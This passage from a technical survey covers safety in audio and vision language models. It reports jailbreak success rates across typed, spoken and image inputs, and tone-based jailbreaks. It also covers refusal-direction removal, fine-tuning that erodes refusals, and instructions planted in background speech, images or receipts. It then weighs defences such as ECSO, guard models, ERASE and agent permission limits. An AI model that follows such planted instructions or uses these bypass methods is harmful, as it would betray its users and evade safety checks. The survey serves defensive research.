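The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the extra line made models more compliant even in text. Speech still nearly tripled Qwen-Audio's compliance rate and multiplied Qwen2-Audio's by about 2.6. The SALMONN models already answered more than half of the typed versions, so their rates had less room to rise.

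Audio without words also affected refusals. When Yang and colleagues attached silence or random noise to typed questions, the share that Qwen-Audio answered harmfully at least once changed by up to 32.58 percentage points. A blank image has a similar effect on vision-language models.

Later studies found smaller average gaps. *JALMBench* (2025) reports that, across 12 audio models, plain harmful requests succeeded 17.0% of the time in text and 21.5% in speech. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a relative loss of safety from text to speech of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal.

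The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe replies to 2.3% of typed requests and 1.8% of spoken ones, so the gap that Yang and colleagues had found in the same model did not appear. The two studies used different requests, judges and sampling settings, and Feng and colleagues asked the model only to respond to the speech, not to give detailed steps.

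By 2026, several leading models refused plain harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese. The table gives the refusal rates for English. The jailbreaks in the table are single messages that disguise or justify the request.

| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, spoken | Jailbreak, typed | Jailbreak, spoken |
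|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 22.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 17.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 24.3% | 29.4% |

The largest loss on plain requests was 0.9 points in English and 1.6 in Chinese. With varied voices and background noise, the largest loss was 4.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash in Chinese. These tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless speech.

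Jailbreaks greatly reduced refusals in both text and speech, but Kimi-Audio was the only model in which they worked better in speech. VoxSafeBench suggests that models favour helpfulness more in text, where they write longer and more detailed unsafe replies, and more often give a short refusal in speech. Some jailbreaks may also lose part of their effect when a synthesiser reads them aloud.

Safety training that carries over to speech for one kind of request may not carry over for another. VoxSafeBench also tests whether models will repeat, format or save credentials such as passwords and account numbers. Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of spoken ones, even though it refused plain harmful requests more often in speech than in text. The open models leaked credentials slightly less often in speech than in text, but did so in more than 60% of cases in both.

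Even refusals that carry over to speech can be fragile. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that audio models inherit their refusals from text training, with no safety training on speech to reinforce them. Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.62% of harmful spoken requests. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a random quarter of a set of harmless spoken questions, the rate was 5.38%. When they used the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful requests, the rate rose to 87.12%.

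That was the worst result among many combinations of model and data, but Qwen2.5-Omni's rate also rose from 0.19% to 37.69% in one test. The audio encoders stayed frozen, so the damage must have come from changes after the encoder. A safety reminder in the system prompt brought the rates back to nearly zero. The study didn't include a model with safety training on speech for comparison, so it doesn't show that such training would have prevented the damage.

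### What close alignment guarantees

In "The Alignment Curse", Chen and colleagues derive a bound that covers any set of replies U. Let f(z) be the probability that the model gives a reply in U from hidden state z. The overall probability of such a reply to typed or spoken input is the average of f(z) over the hidden states for that type of input.

Because f(z) is always between 0 and 1, the two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. This is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of hidden states. If the KL divergence, which equals 0 when two distributions are identical, is at most δ, Pinsker's inequality gives

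|P_audio(U) − P_text(U)| ≤ TV ≤ √(δ/2)

The limit is 0.10 for δ = 0.02, as before, but rises to 1 for δ = 2. Any two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the bound gives no information when δ = 2.

The set U can contain harmful answers or refusals, so the same alignment carries both jailbreak weaknesses and safety protections over from text to speech. If δ = 0.02, a jailbreak that works 80% of the time in text must work at least 70% of the time in speech, and a plain harmful request that succeeds 3% of the time in text can succeed at most 13% of the time in speech. The 13% limit is less reassuring because it allows the risk to more than quadruple. To guarantee at most 4% in speech, δ would have to be 0.0002, a hundred times smaller.

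Chen and colleagues estimated the KL divergence by training a classifier to distinguish hidden states produced by speech from those produced by text. If the classifier gives a state probability s of coming from speech, then s/(1 − s) estimates how much more likely that state is under speech than under text. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the speech states gives the estimate of the divergence. If the classifier misses a real difference, the estimate will be too low.

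A speech synthesiser read three kinds of text jailbreak aloud. One kind uses persuasion, one uses strategies that a program discovers automatically, and one nests the request inside formatted text. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how specific and convincing the harmful help was. The bound also applies to the average of such a score.

| Model and jailbreak | Estimated KL divergence | Largest difference allowed | Typed score | Spoken score |
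|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, discovered strategies | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, nested formatting | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni, persuasion | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni, discovered strategies | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni, nested formatting | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

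The first two differences, 0.09 and 0.25, fall within their limits. InteractiveOmni's spoken and typed states were far apart, and its jailbreak scores fell much more in speech. Within Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the divergence does not reliably predict the size of the drop. Scores fell by 0.25 for discovered strategies and 0.26 for nested formatting, although the divergence for nested formatting was 15 times as large. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formatted jailbreaks may have lost some of their meaning when the synthesiser read them aloud.

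Across five omni-models, the typed jailbreaks scored 0.71 to 0.87 on average, and their spoken versions scored 0.45 to 0.70. Four attacks designed for audio scored 0.23 to 0.62. An attacker with only a microphone can therefore do fairly well by reading a text jailbreak aloud.

Plain harmful requests scored only 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so protection also carried over. However, the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% to 26%, which suggests that models often neither refused nor helped when they heard the request. Chen and colleagues also report that the divergence for plain requests can fall below 2, but this only weakly supports their explanation, because a divergence just under 2 still allows almost any difference in behaviour.

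The bound gives a sufficient condition, so protection can carry over even when that condition is not met. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the bound also gives no assurance against recordings altered to make the spoken and typed states differ. It also assumes that a recording and its transcript should get the same reply. If the speaker's voice is a reason for caution, a model that treats the recording like its transcript will give the wrong answer.

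### Risks that a transcript leaves out

The second half of VoxSafeBench tests this case. In one example, someone asks how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. An adult should get instructions, but if the voice is a child's, the model should suggest getting an adult to help. The researchers checked that every transcript was harmless on its own. A system prompt reminded the models that the speaker, tone and background might matter.

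They counted a reply as aware of the risk if it mentioned the cue and then warned the user, declined or redirected them. They also asked the models directly about each cue, such as whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. In a third test, they wrote the cue into the transcript. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni:

| Model and cue | Identified the cue when asked | Risk-aware reply, cue heard | Risk-aware reply, cue written |
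|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, child in background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, child speaking | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, slurred speech | 81.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, child in background | 96.0% | 49.3% | 68.0% |
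| Qwen3-Omni, angry voice | 48.0% | 1.3% | 22.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually identify a child's voice, and it usually responded appropriately when told in writing that the speaker was a child, but it often failed to adjust its reply when it only heard the voice. The gap was largest in the standard version of Qwen3-Omni, which identified a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of its replies. Vision-language models show a similar pattern when they recognise a hazard in a picture and then ignore it.

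Anger is different, because writing the cue down didn't help much. The models may not have learned to calm an angry person before explaining how to use a freshly sharpened knife. It is also more debatable whether they should do this than whether they should give driving directions to someone who sounds drunk.

The scoring may understate safety somewhat, because a cautious reply gets no credit unless it mentions the cue. Synthetic speech probably doesn't explain the failures. When three adults recorded the scripts for anger, a child in the background and unsafe background sounds, the average rates of risk-aware replies rose by only 2.4 to 3.2 points.

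Background speech, such as a television playing near a voice assistant, can also contain instructions. VoxSafeBench placed an unsafe request in the background of a harmless one, and models gave unsafe replies in about 5% to 15% of these tests. Depending on the model, 47% to 82% of the unsafe replies involved a background request that the same model handled safely when it heard it alone.

A speaker's tone can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Feng and colleagues synthesised 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities, keeping the words and the speaker the same. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe replies to 1.2% of the typed requests, 3.3% of those in a neutral voice and 8.0% of those in an angry voice. At the highest intensity of anger, the rate was 16.9%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate stayed below 0.4% for every emotion.

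No single emotion was the most dangerous for all ten models. Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity often carries the greatest risk, but their evidence is weak. When they tested each model with its most dangerous emotion, medium intensity produced the highest rate of unsafe replies in only five of the ten. Some differences were also tiny. For example, Qwen2-Audio gave 12, 18 and 13 unsafe replies out of 520 at low, medium and high intensity.

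One possible explanation is that emotion moves the model's hidden states away from refusal. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured Qwen2-Audio's states along a refusal direction and found an average of +0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the same model gave unsafe replies to 1.5% of requests whether the voice was neutral or fearful, so a shift along this direction may not be enough to change the answer.

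### Why speech may transfer better than images

Spoken and typed requests seem to use much of the same refusal mechanism. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for it in five audio models. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards starting its reply with a refusal:

G = log Σ exp(z_refuse) − log Σ exp(z_comply)

The first sum covers the model's raw scores for first words such as "Sorry", and the second covers words such as "Sure". A higher G means the model leans more towards refusing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing a refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the average G for harmful speech from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the matching direction at the projector lowered it by only 0.013. Removing a layer-16 direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as removing the one computed from speech.

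This fits the idea that the model reuses its text refusals, but the direction doesn't represent harmfulness alone. Most of the harmful requests were commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so part of the direction may reflect phrasing. When Foo and Lee used more natural harmless questions, removing the direction lowered G by only 1.79. A change in G also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's.

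The MARS experiments showed that a refusal direction from text also works on images, so a shared direction can't be what distinguishes speech from images. But Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful speech in Foo and Lee's baseline test without steering, whereas the vision-language models in the MARS study refused few unsafe images until the researchers steered them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the image tests mostly asked for captions.

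A likely reason for the difference is that a spoken sentence, unlike a scene, has an almost exact text equivalent. Developers train audio models on recordings paired with transcripts, which encourages the models to process a spoken request much like a typed one. A photograph of chemicals on a kitchen table could have many accurate captions, few of which would mention a danger. A spoken request would therefore resemble the text on which the model learned to refuse, but a scene often would not.

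This is an inference, because none of these studies tested it directly, but two earlier results fit it. All ten vision-language models that Li and colleagues tested refused written requests in images more often than depicted hazards, and VoxSafeBench found that audio models handle harmful words much better than harmless words spoken in a worrying voice or setting. If the inference is right, the important distinction is whether a transcript captures the input, and models should treat written words in an image more like speech than like a photograph.

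The leaked credentials count against a simple version of this explanation, because Gemini-3-Pro protected a password much less well in speech than in text, even though a spoken password has a text equivalent. Differences in training could also explain the results without any special role for transcripts. Developers can convert a text safety dataset to speech automatically, but making good pictures of hazards takes much more work, so recent audio models may have had more safety training in speech than vision-language models have had on scenes.

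To separate these explanations, researchers could take an omni-model without safety training, use only text to train it to refuse harmful requests, and then test it on the same requests typed, spoken, written in an image and shown as a scene. They would need to check that the model understood each version, and include harmless requests to measure over-refusal. If transfer depends on text equivalents, refusals should carry over well to speech and text in images, but poorly to scenes. They should also carry over less well to speech in an otherwise similar model that learned from recordings without transcripts.

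## Defences and the step each one acts on

A developer can check a request before it reaches the model, change how the model handles it, or check the answer afterwards. For a jailbreak, the three-step formula then becomes the middle part of a longer one:

P(harm gets through) = P(request passes the input filter) × P(harmful answer, given that) × P(answer passes the output check, given both)

In the invented example from the background section, the model gave a harmful answer to 2.9% of typed requests and to 34% of the same requests drawn as images. An output check that misses one harmful answer in ten would cut these rates to 0.29% and 3.4%. Both rates fall by the same factor, so images remain nearly twelve times as risky. An input filter that covers only typed text would lower the rate for typed requests and leave the rate for images at 34%.

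The chance that an attack gets past each step depends on the steps before it, so multiplying miss rates from separate tests can make a system look safer than it is. For example, a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also make the answer harder to recognise.

### Converting images and speech to text

Developers have more safety data and better-tested filters for text than for anything else, so one option is to turn every input into text before checking it. In a cascaded system, the language model receives only this text. A system built on an omni-model can instead transcribe a recording only for the filter, and pass the recording itself to the model if the transcript looks safe.

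Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, applied the idea to images. They first gave five open vision-language models harmful typed requests with harmless pictures attached. Four of the models replied harmlessly only about 20% of the time, though all five did so nearly 100% of the time without the pictures. Some models could also recognise their unsafe answers after writing them. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B judged the safety of 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, with over 95% accuracy.

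Their method, ECSO, uses both findings:

1. The model answers the request with the image, as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption for the image. It has the user's question in front of it, so the caption can cover the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

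ECSO therefore first checks the model's output and converts the image only if the output fails that check. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies that were harmless on a benchmark that puts most of the harmful content in the image.

| Picture | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Rendered text | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Generated scene with text | 48.8% | 86.4% |

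(The paper prints lower starting averages for the last two rows, 31.7% and 32.1%. But its scores for the eight categories average 48.1% and 48.8%, and these match the improvements it reports.)

Gou and colleagues left out five of the benchmark's 13 harm categories because even text-only models did badly on them. Conversion can restore only the refusals that the language model learned from text.

On three ordinary benchmarks, the five models wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of their answers, and their scores hardly changed. The questions in those benchmarks aren't designed to look dangerous, so these results are weak evidence about over-refusal. ECSO also needs at least two passes through the model for every request with an image, and four when an answer fails the check.

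Removing the image may matter less than ECSO's full name, "Eyes Closed, Safety On", suggests. On harmful requests paired with harmless pictures, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless replies by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. With the image left in for the second attempt, the share was still 85.6%, so most of the gain must have come from other parts of the method, such as the self-check and the instruction to be harmless. Leaving the image in lowered the share more when the image itself contained the harmful content.

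A recent test points the same way. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, ran ECSO on five commercial models. They disguised harmful requests as computer code or formal logic and typed them in full, either alone or with an unrelated picture. These are some of the attack success rates with ECSO switched on:

| Model and disguise | Typed request alone | With an unrelated picture |
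|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, code | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 68% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 79% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 56% | 41% |

ECSO acts only when the input includes an image, so it did almost nothing for the typed requests. Adding a picture without ECSO changed the success rate by between −9 and +1 points. With ECSO, a blank white picture worked as well as the original, and its caption can't have revealed anything about the request. The benefit therefore probably came from making the model check its answer and try again. If so, an operator could get the same benefit by running the check on every request, with or without a picture.

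Attaching a picture to every request would be a poor substitute because it makes models refuse many more harmless requests. Even without ECSO, these refusals rose from 3% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 22% to 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang, Guan and colleagues then attached a picture only when a small model detected a disguised request, which returned refusals of harmless requests to about their normal level in the three models they tested. The detector caught nearly all the requests disguised as code but only 12% to 16% of those disguised as formal logic, so most of the logic attacks went through without a picture.

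In the same study, SAGE, a defence based on prompting, worked on typed text but did little against images. It cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 54% to 4% when the researchers typed requests disguised as mathematics, but only from 34% to 33% when they drew the same requests as images.

### What a transcript or caption leaves out

Transcription keeps the words of a spoken request, but it takes time and makes mistakes. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports a delay of 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcription with a small model and another 50 to 100 for the text filter. Users of a live voice agent can notice this delay. Speech recognisers typically get 8% to 12% of words wrong in noisy recordings. If someone says "transfer 1000" and the transcript reads "transfer 100", the filter checks a different request from the one the model receives.

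A perfect transcript would still leave out the speaker's age, a threatening tone or a gunshot in the background. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, add a second detector to cover these. One part of their system transcribes the recording and classifies the text. The other takes the sound itself and scores it for cues such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice or an explosion. Simple rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule against faked statements by public figures could be

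block if s ≥ τ₁ and c ≥ τ₂

where s is the score for a public figure's voice, c is the score for misinformation in the transcript, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. Neither score would be enough alone. An operator can change the rules without retraining either detector.

On the speech part of the researchers' own benchmark, AudioGuard judged both the sound and the words correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 acting as a judge. On four outside benchmarks, its lead was only 1 to 6 points. The first comparison favours AudioGuard because the researchers trained it on their own risk categories. They also kept only unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript filters had missed, so the benchmark can't show how often such filters fail in normal use.

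Some of the figures also conflict. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard reportedly got both parts right 89.0% of the time but the sound part right only 79.0% of the time. These figures can't both be correct if the sound part was judged the same way in each, because getting both parts right includes getting the sound part right.

Passing the full recording to the main model doesn't guarantee that it will use the tone. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models on recordings in which the words suggested one answer and the voice another. The models followed the words 78% of the time. Even in the model that followed the words most often, a simple classifier could identify the speaker from the vectors entering the language model, so information about the voice had reached it. This resembles the VoxSafeBench results on children's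 voices. A separate sound detector helps because the system's rules use its score even if the model wouldn't.

Captions lose more information than transcripts, because a picture has no single correct description. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I want to fly" beside a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. A text filter could detect this risk if it received the message together with the caption "a person standing on the edge of a roof". It would miss the risk if it checked them separately, or if the caption read "a city at sunset".

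Requests that point at part of an image cause a similar problem. Suppose a user uploads a long instruction sheet and types "follow step 3". The typed words are harmless, and a caption might say only "a page of printed instructions". Even a full transcript would surround step 3 with ordinary text. Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, therefore check the requested action together with the part of the image it applies to. Their filter finds the text and objects in the image, keeps up to five that the user could mean, and estimates the risk pᵢ of carrying out the request on each. It passes the request to the model only if

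max pᵢ < τ_s and q ≥ τ_q

where q measures how reliably the filter has read the image and found the right part. The filter blocks a request if any likely reading is dangerous, or if it can't tell what the user is pointing at.

In tests on four older open models, COMIC cut the success rate of FigStep, an attack that puts requests in images as text, from 12–59% to about 0.1%. It added 0.24 to 0.65 seconds per request. The drop is large, but the exact figures are hard to trust. The test had 500 requests, so even one success would be 0.2%. COMIC also appeared to raise MiniGPT-4's score on ordinary questions from 20.0 to 24.9, but it only passes or blocks requests, so it can't improve the answers.

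Oaphy and colleagues say that the filter fails when it can't find small or stylised text, and when the danger is spread across several parts of an image that each look harmless.

### Guard models for several modalities

A guard model can also take the image or recording directly, without conversion. Zhu and colleagues built one, OmniGuard, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video, audio and combinations of text with images. For each input, OmniGuard gives a verdict, names the kind of harm and explains its reasoning.

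The researchers also tested whether a guard can learn about safety in some modalities and apply it in another. They trained versions on three modalities and tested them on the fourth. They scored the results with F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged inputs that really are unsafe and R is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags. The table gives F1 out of 100.

| Modality tested | Included in safety training | Left out |
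|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving out a modality lowered the score by at most 3.4 points. The paper gives overall averages of 81.8 and 79.4, but these match the averages of only the first three rows. Including audio, the averages are 77.5 and 75.8.

Transfer looks much stronger in guard models than in the models they protect, partly because a guard has an easier job. It is always asked whether the input is safe, and every training example rewards answering that question. An assistant has to answer many kinds of requests and notice danger without being asked about it. Similarly, vision-language models often identified a hazard when asked about it directly but missed it otherwise.

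The guard's base model, Qwen2.5-Omni, had also been trained on text, images, video and audio, so the guard lacked only safety examples in the modality left out. The result is good evidence that an omni-model's ability to recognise harmful content applies across modalities, but it doesn't show that an assistant built on the same model would refuse harmful requests.

Scores on audio were slightly higher when audio was left out of training. Zhu and colleagues trace this to the version trained with audio but without text, which lowered the "included" score because it did worse on a text safety test read aloud by a synthesiser. This fits the idea that safety training carries over well between text and speech.

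An average over a whole modality can hide large weaknesses. The 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard scored 87.8 on the synthesised speech but 43.7 on MuTox, a set of toxic and harmless speech. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed to check conversations about images, labelled every picture safe when it had to judge pictures on their own. Its F1 was 0, but its accuracy was 64.2% because that share of the pictures was safe.

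Training on explanations as well as labels raised OmniGuard's F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points in each modality. The explanations mattered more for inputs that combined text with another modality. On two of three such tests, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the untrained version. But a guard that writes an explanation for each input is slower than one that only outputs a label.

False alarms are another drawback, and they make up a larger share of flagged requests when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a guard catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 100 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven flagged requests would be harmless.

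### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Other defences change how the model handles the input. Mixed-modality safety training, steering and stronger attention to hazards aim to make the model refuse harmful requests more often, so they don't help against planted commands that are harmless in themselves. A defence against those commands has to make the model less likely to act on planted words. Rendering untrusted text as images does this.

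Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, train a model to ignore planted instructions in images, audio and video. Their method, ERASE, starts with two copies of the same model. One stays fixed and acts as the teacher, while the other is the student. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a picture, recording or video with a planted instruction in a known place.
2. Make a second version with that part blanked out, using a white patch, silence or black frames.
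3. Give the student the version with the instruction and let it write an answer.
4. Give the teacher the blanked version and the student's answer so far, and compare the two models' predictions for each next token.
5. Adjust the student so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.

If x is the input with the planted instruction, x̄ is the blanked version and y is the student's answer, training lowers the average over t of

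KL(p_teacher(· | x̄, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The loss is zero when the student answers as if the instruction were not there. The teacher still has the rest of the picture or recording, so the student also learns to keep using it. After training, the student works without blanking or information about where an instruction might be.

Hong and colleagues trained and tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of the user's questions that the model answered correctly. The last column counts cases where the model followed the planted instruction either partly or fully.

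| Model and input | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, attacked, with ERASE | Attacks followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, audio | 60.6% | 25.9% | 60.1% | 18.4% → 0.0% |
| 3B, images | 51.7% | 42.6% | 54.1% | 4.8% → 0.0% |
| 3B, video | 38.0% | 20.2% | 39.4% | 29.0% → 0.0% |
| 7B, audio | 66.6% | 32.3% | 63.4% | 12.4% → 0.0% |
| 7B, images | 59.3% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 9.4% → 0.0% |
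| 7B, video | 38.3% | 27.4% | 39.4% | 18.7% → 0.0% |

Planted speech cut the 3B model's accuracy by almost 35 points, though the model followed the attacker only 18.4% of the time. A defence can therefore stop the model from ever following the attacker and still leave the user with a wrong answer. In the same test, ARGUS, an earlier method that steers hidden states, cut the 18.4% to 0.1%, but accuracy rose only to 33.1%.

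To see why, the researchers compared each model's next-token predictions with and without the planted speech. They measured the difference as KL divergence averaged over both directions, where 0 means the speech had no influence. The divergence was 6.26 with no defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. ARGUS blocked the output the attacker wanted, but the planted words still strongly affected what the model wrote.

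A warning alone was an unreliable defence. A defensive system prompt made the models follow instructions in video more often, raising the rate from 29.0% to 38.2% in the 3B model and from 18.7% to 32.8% in the 7B model.

ERASE had only a small advantage over SecOPD, a similar training method designed for text. SecOPD also brought obedience to zero in all six tests, and it answered more questions correctly than ERASE in one of them, 7B audio. The blanking does more to limit side effects. When the teacher received the original recording instead of a blanked one, the student got 22.1% of words wrong when transcribing ordinary speech, compared with 8.8% with blanking and 7.9% for the untrained model. ERASE's average accuracy on six general tests stayed within a point of the untrained model's.

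The attacks in these tests were simple. Each planted instruction had its own block beside the picture or its own stretch of the recording or video, and asked for a random string. Hong and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such attackers did much better against rendered text than attackers who used fixed wordings.

The tests also leave out cases where the user needs the words in the image. If someone photographs the café sign and asks for a translation, a model that treats the sign as blank will fail. ERASE probably doesn't cause this failure, since the trained 3B models still scored 79% to 81% on a general test of reading text in images, compared with 82% before. But a better test would use the same sign with three requests: describe the café, translate the sign, and do what the sign says. The model should ignore the words entirely only when asked to describe the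 café.

### Checking the answer

An output check examines only the model's reply, so it doesn't depend on the modality of the request. Dangerous instructions in a reply are equally dangerous whether the user typed the request, spoke it or hid it in a picture. The check doesn't need to decode a hidden request, because the model has already done so. Developers can also train the check on text alone.

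Azulay and colleagues encoded harmful requests in pictures and ran a text classifier on the answers. The classifier, which had only 0.6 billion parameters, flagged most of the answers that complied and few of the refusals.

An output check that waits for the finished answer delays all of it, while one that runs as the model writes may let the user read the first part before it stops the rest. A check on the output text alone also misses answers that are dangerous only because of the input. If a user uploads a picture of bleach and asks "Should I drink all of this?", the reply "Yes, go ahead" contains nothing alarming. Instructions for using a power drill also look harmless, but they are dangerous if the user is a child. When a model answers by marking a point on an image, the reply may be just a pair of numbers, which are meaningless without the image.

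The check could catch these cases if it also received the picture or recording. But then it would have to understand the input, and its accuracy would again depend on the modality.

### Limiting what an agent can do

With an AI agent, the harm may be an action instead of a text. An agent that sends a private file to a stranger might report only "Done". By the time an output check reads that, the file has gone. For a planted command, the risk is roughly

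P(damage) = P(command recovered) × P(taken as a request) × P(system permits the action)

If ordinary software enforces the permissions, the model's output can't override them. Setting the last term to zero for an action blocks it completely, whether the command came from a web page, a screenshot or a voice in the background. This is the only defence here that still works when the model fully follows the attacker's instructions.

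Suppose an agent reads photographed receipts and fills in expense claims, and someone prints a command on a receipt telling it to email the user's files to an outside address. The agent can't obey if it can only read receipts and edit the claim form. If it needs email for other work, the system could restrict it to known addresses or ask the user to confirm before it emails a new one. The confirmation should show the actual recipient and attachments rather than a summary written by the model, which the planted command could have made misleading.

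Permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the agent needs. An attacker could write a command on the receipt to enter a higher amount, and editing amounts is the agent's job. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, and people who must approve every small step may stop reading the requests. It makes sense to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, particularly after the agent has processed untrusted material.

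### What developers use and report

Commercial systems combine several of these defences. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from deeplearning.ai, describes an input filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screen each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the system refuses flagged prompts or sends them to a weaker model. Anthropic warns that these precautions are imperfect and can interfere with legitimate work.

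Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model without the extra safeguards for general use, achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. It also tested the later Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection and for malicious uses of agents that write code or operate a computer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved the results, so the same model can be safer in one product than in another.

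Agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots, so tests of them can involve images as well as text. A single score for prompt injection doesn't show whether the model resists commands equally well in screenshots and in a web page's text. OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o was more informative because it compared typed and spoken versions of the same safety tests. Developers could extend that comparison to requests written inside images, hazards shown in pictures, and commands planted in screenshots or background speech.
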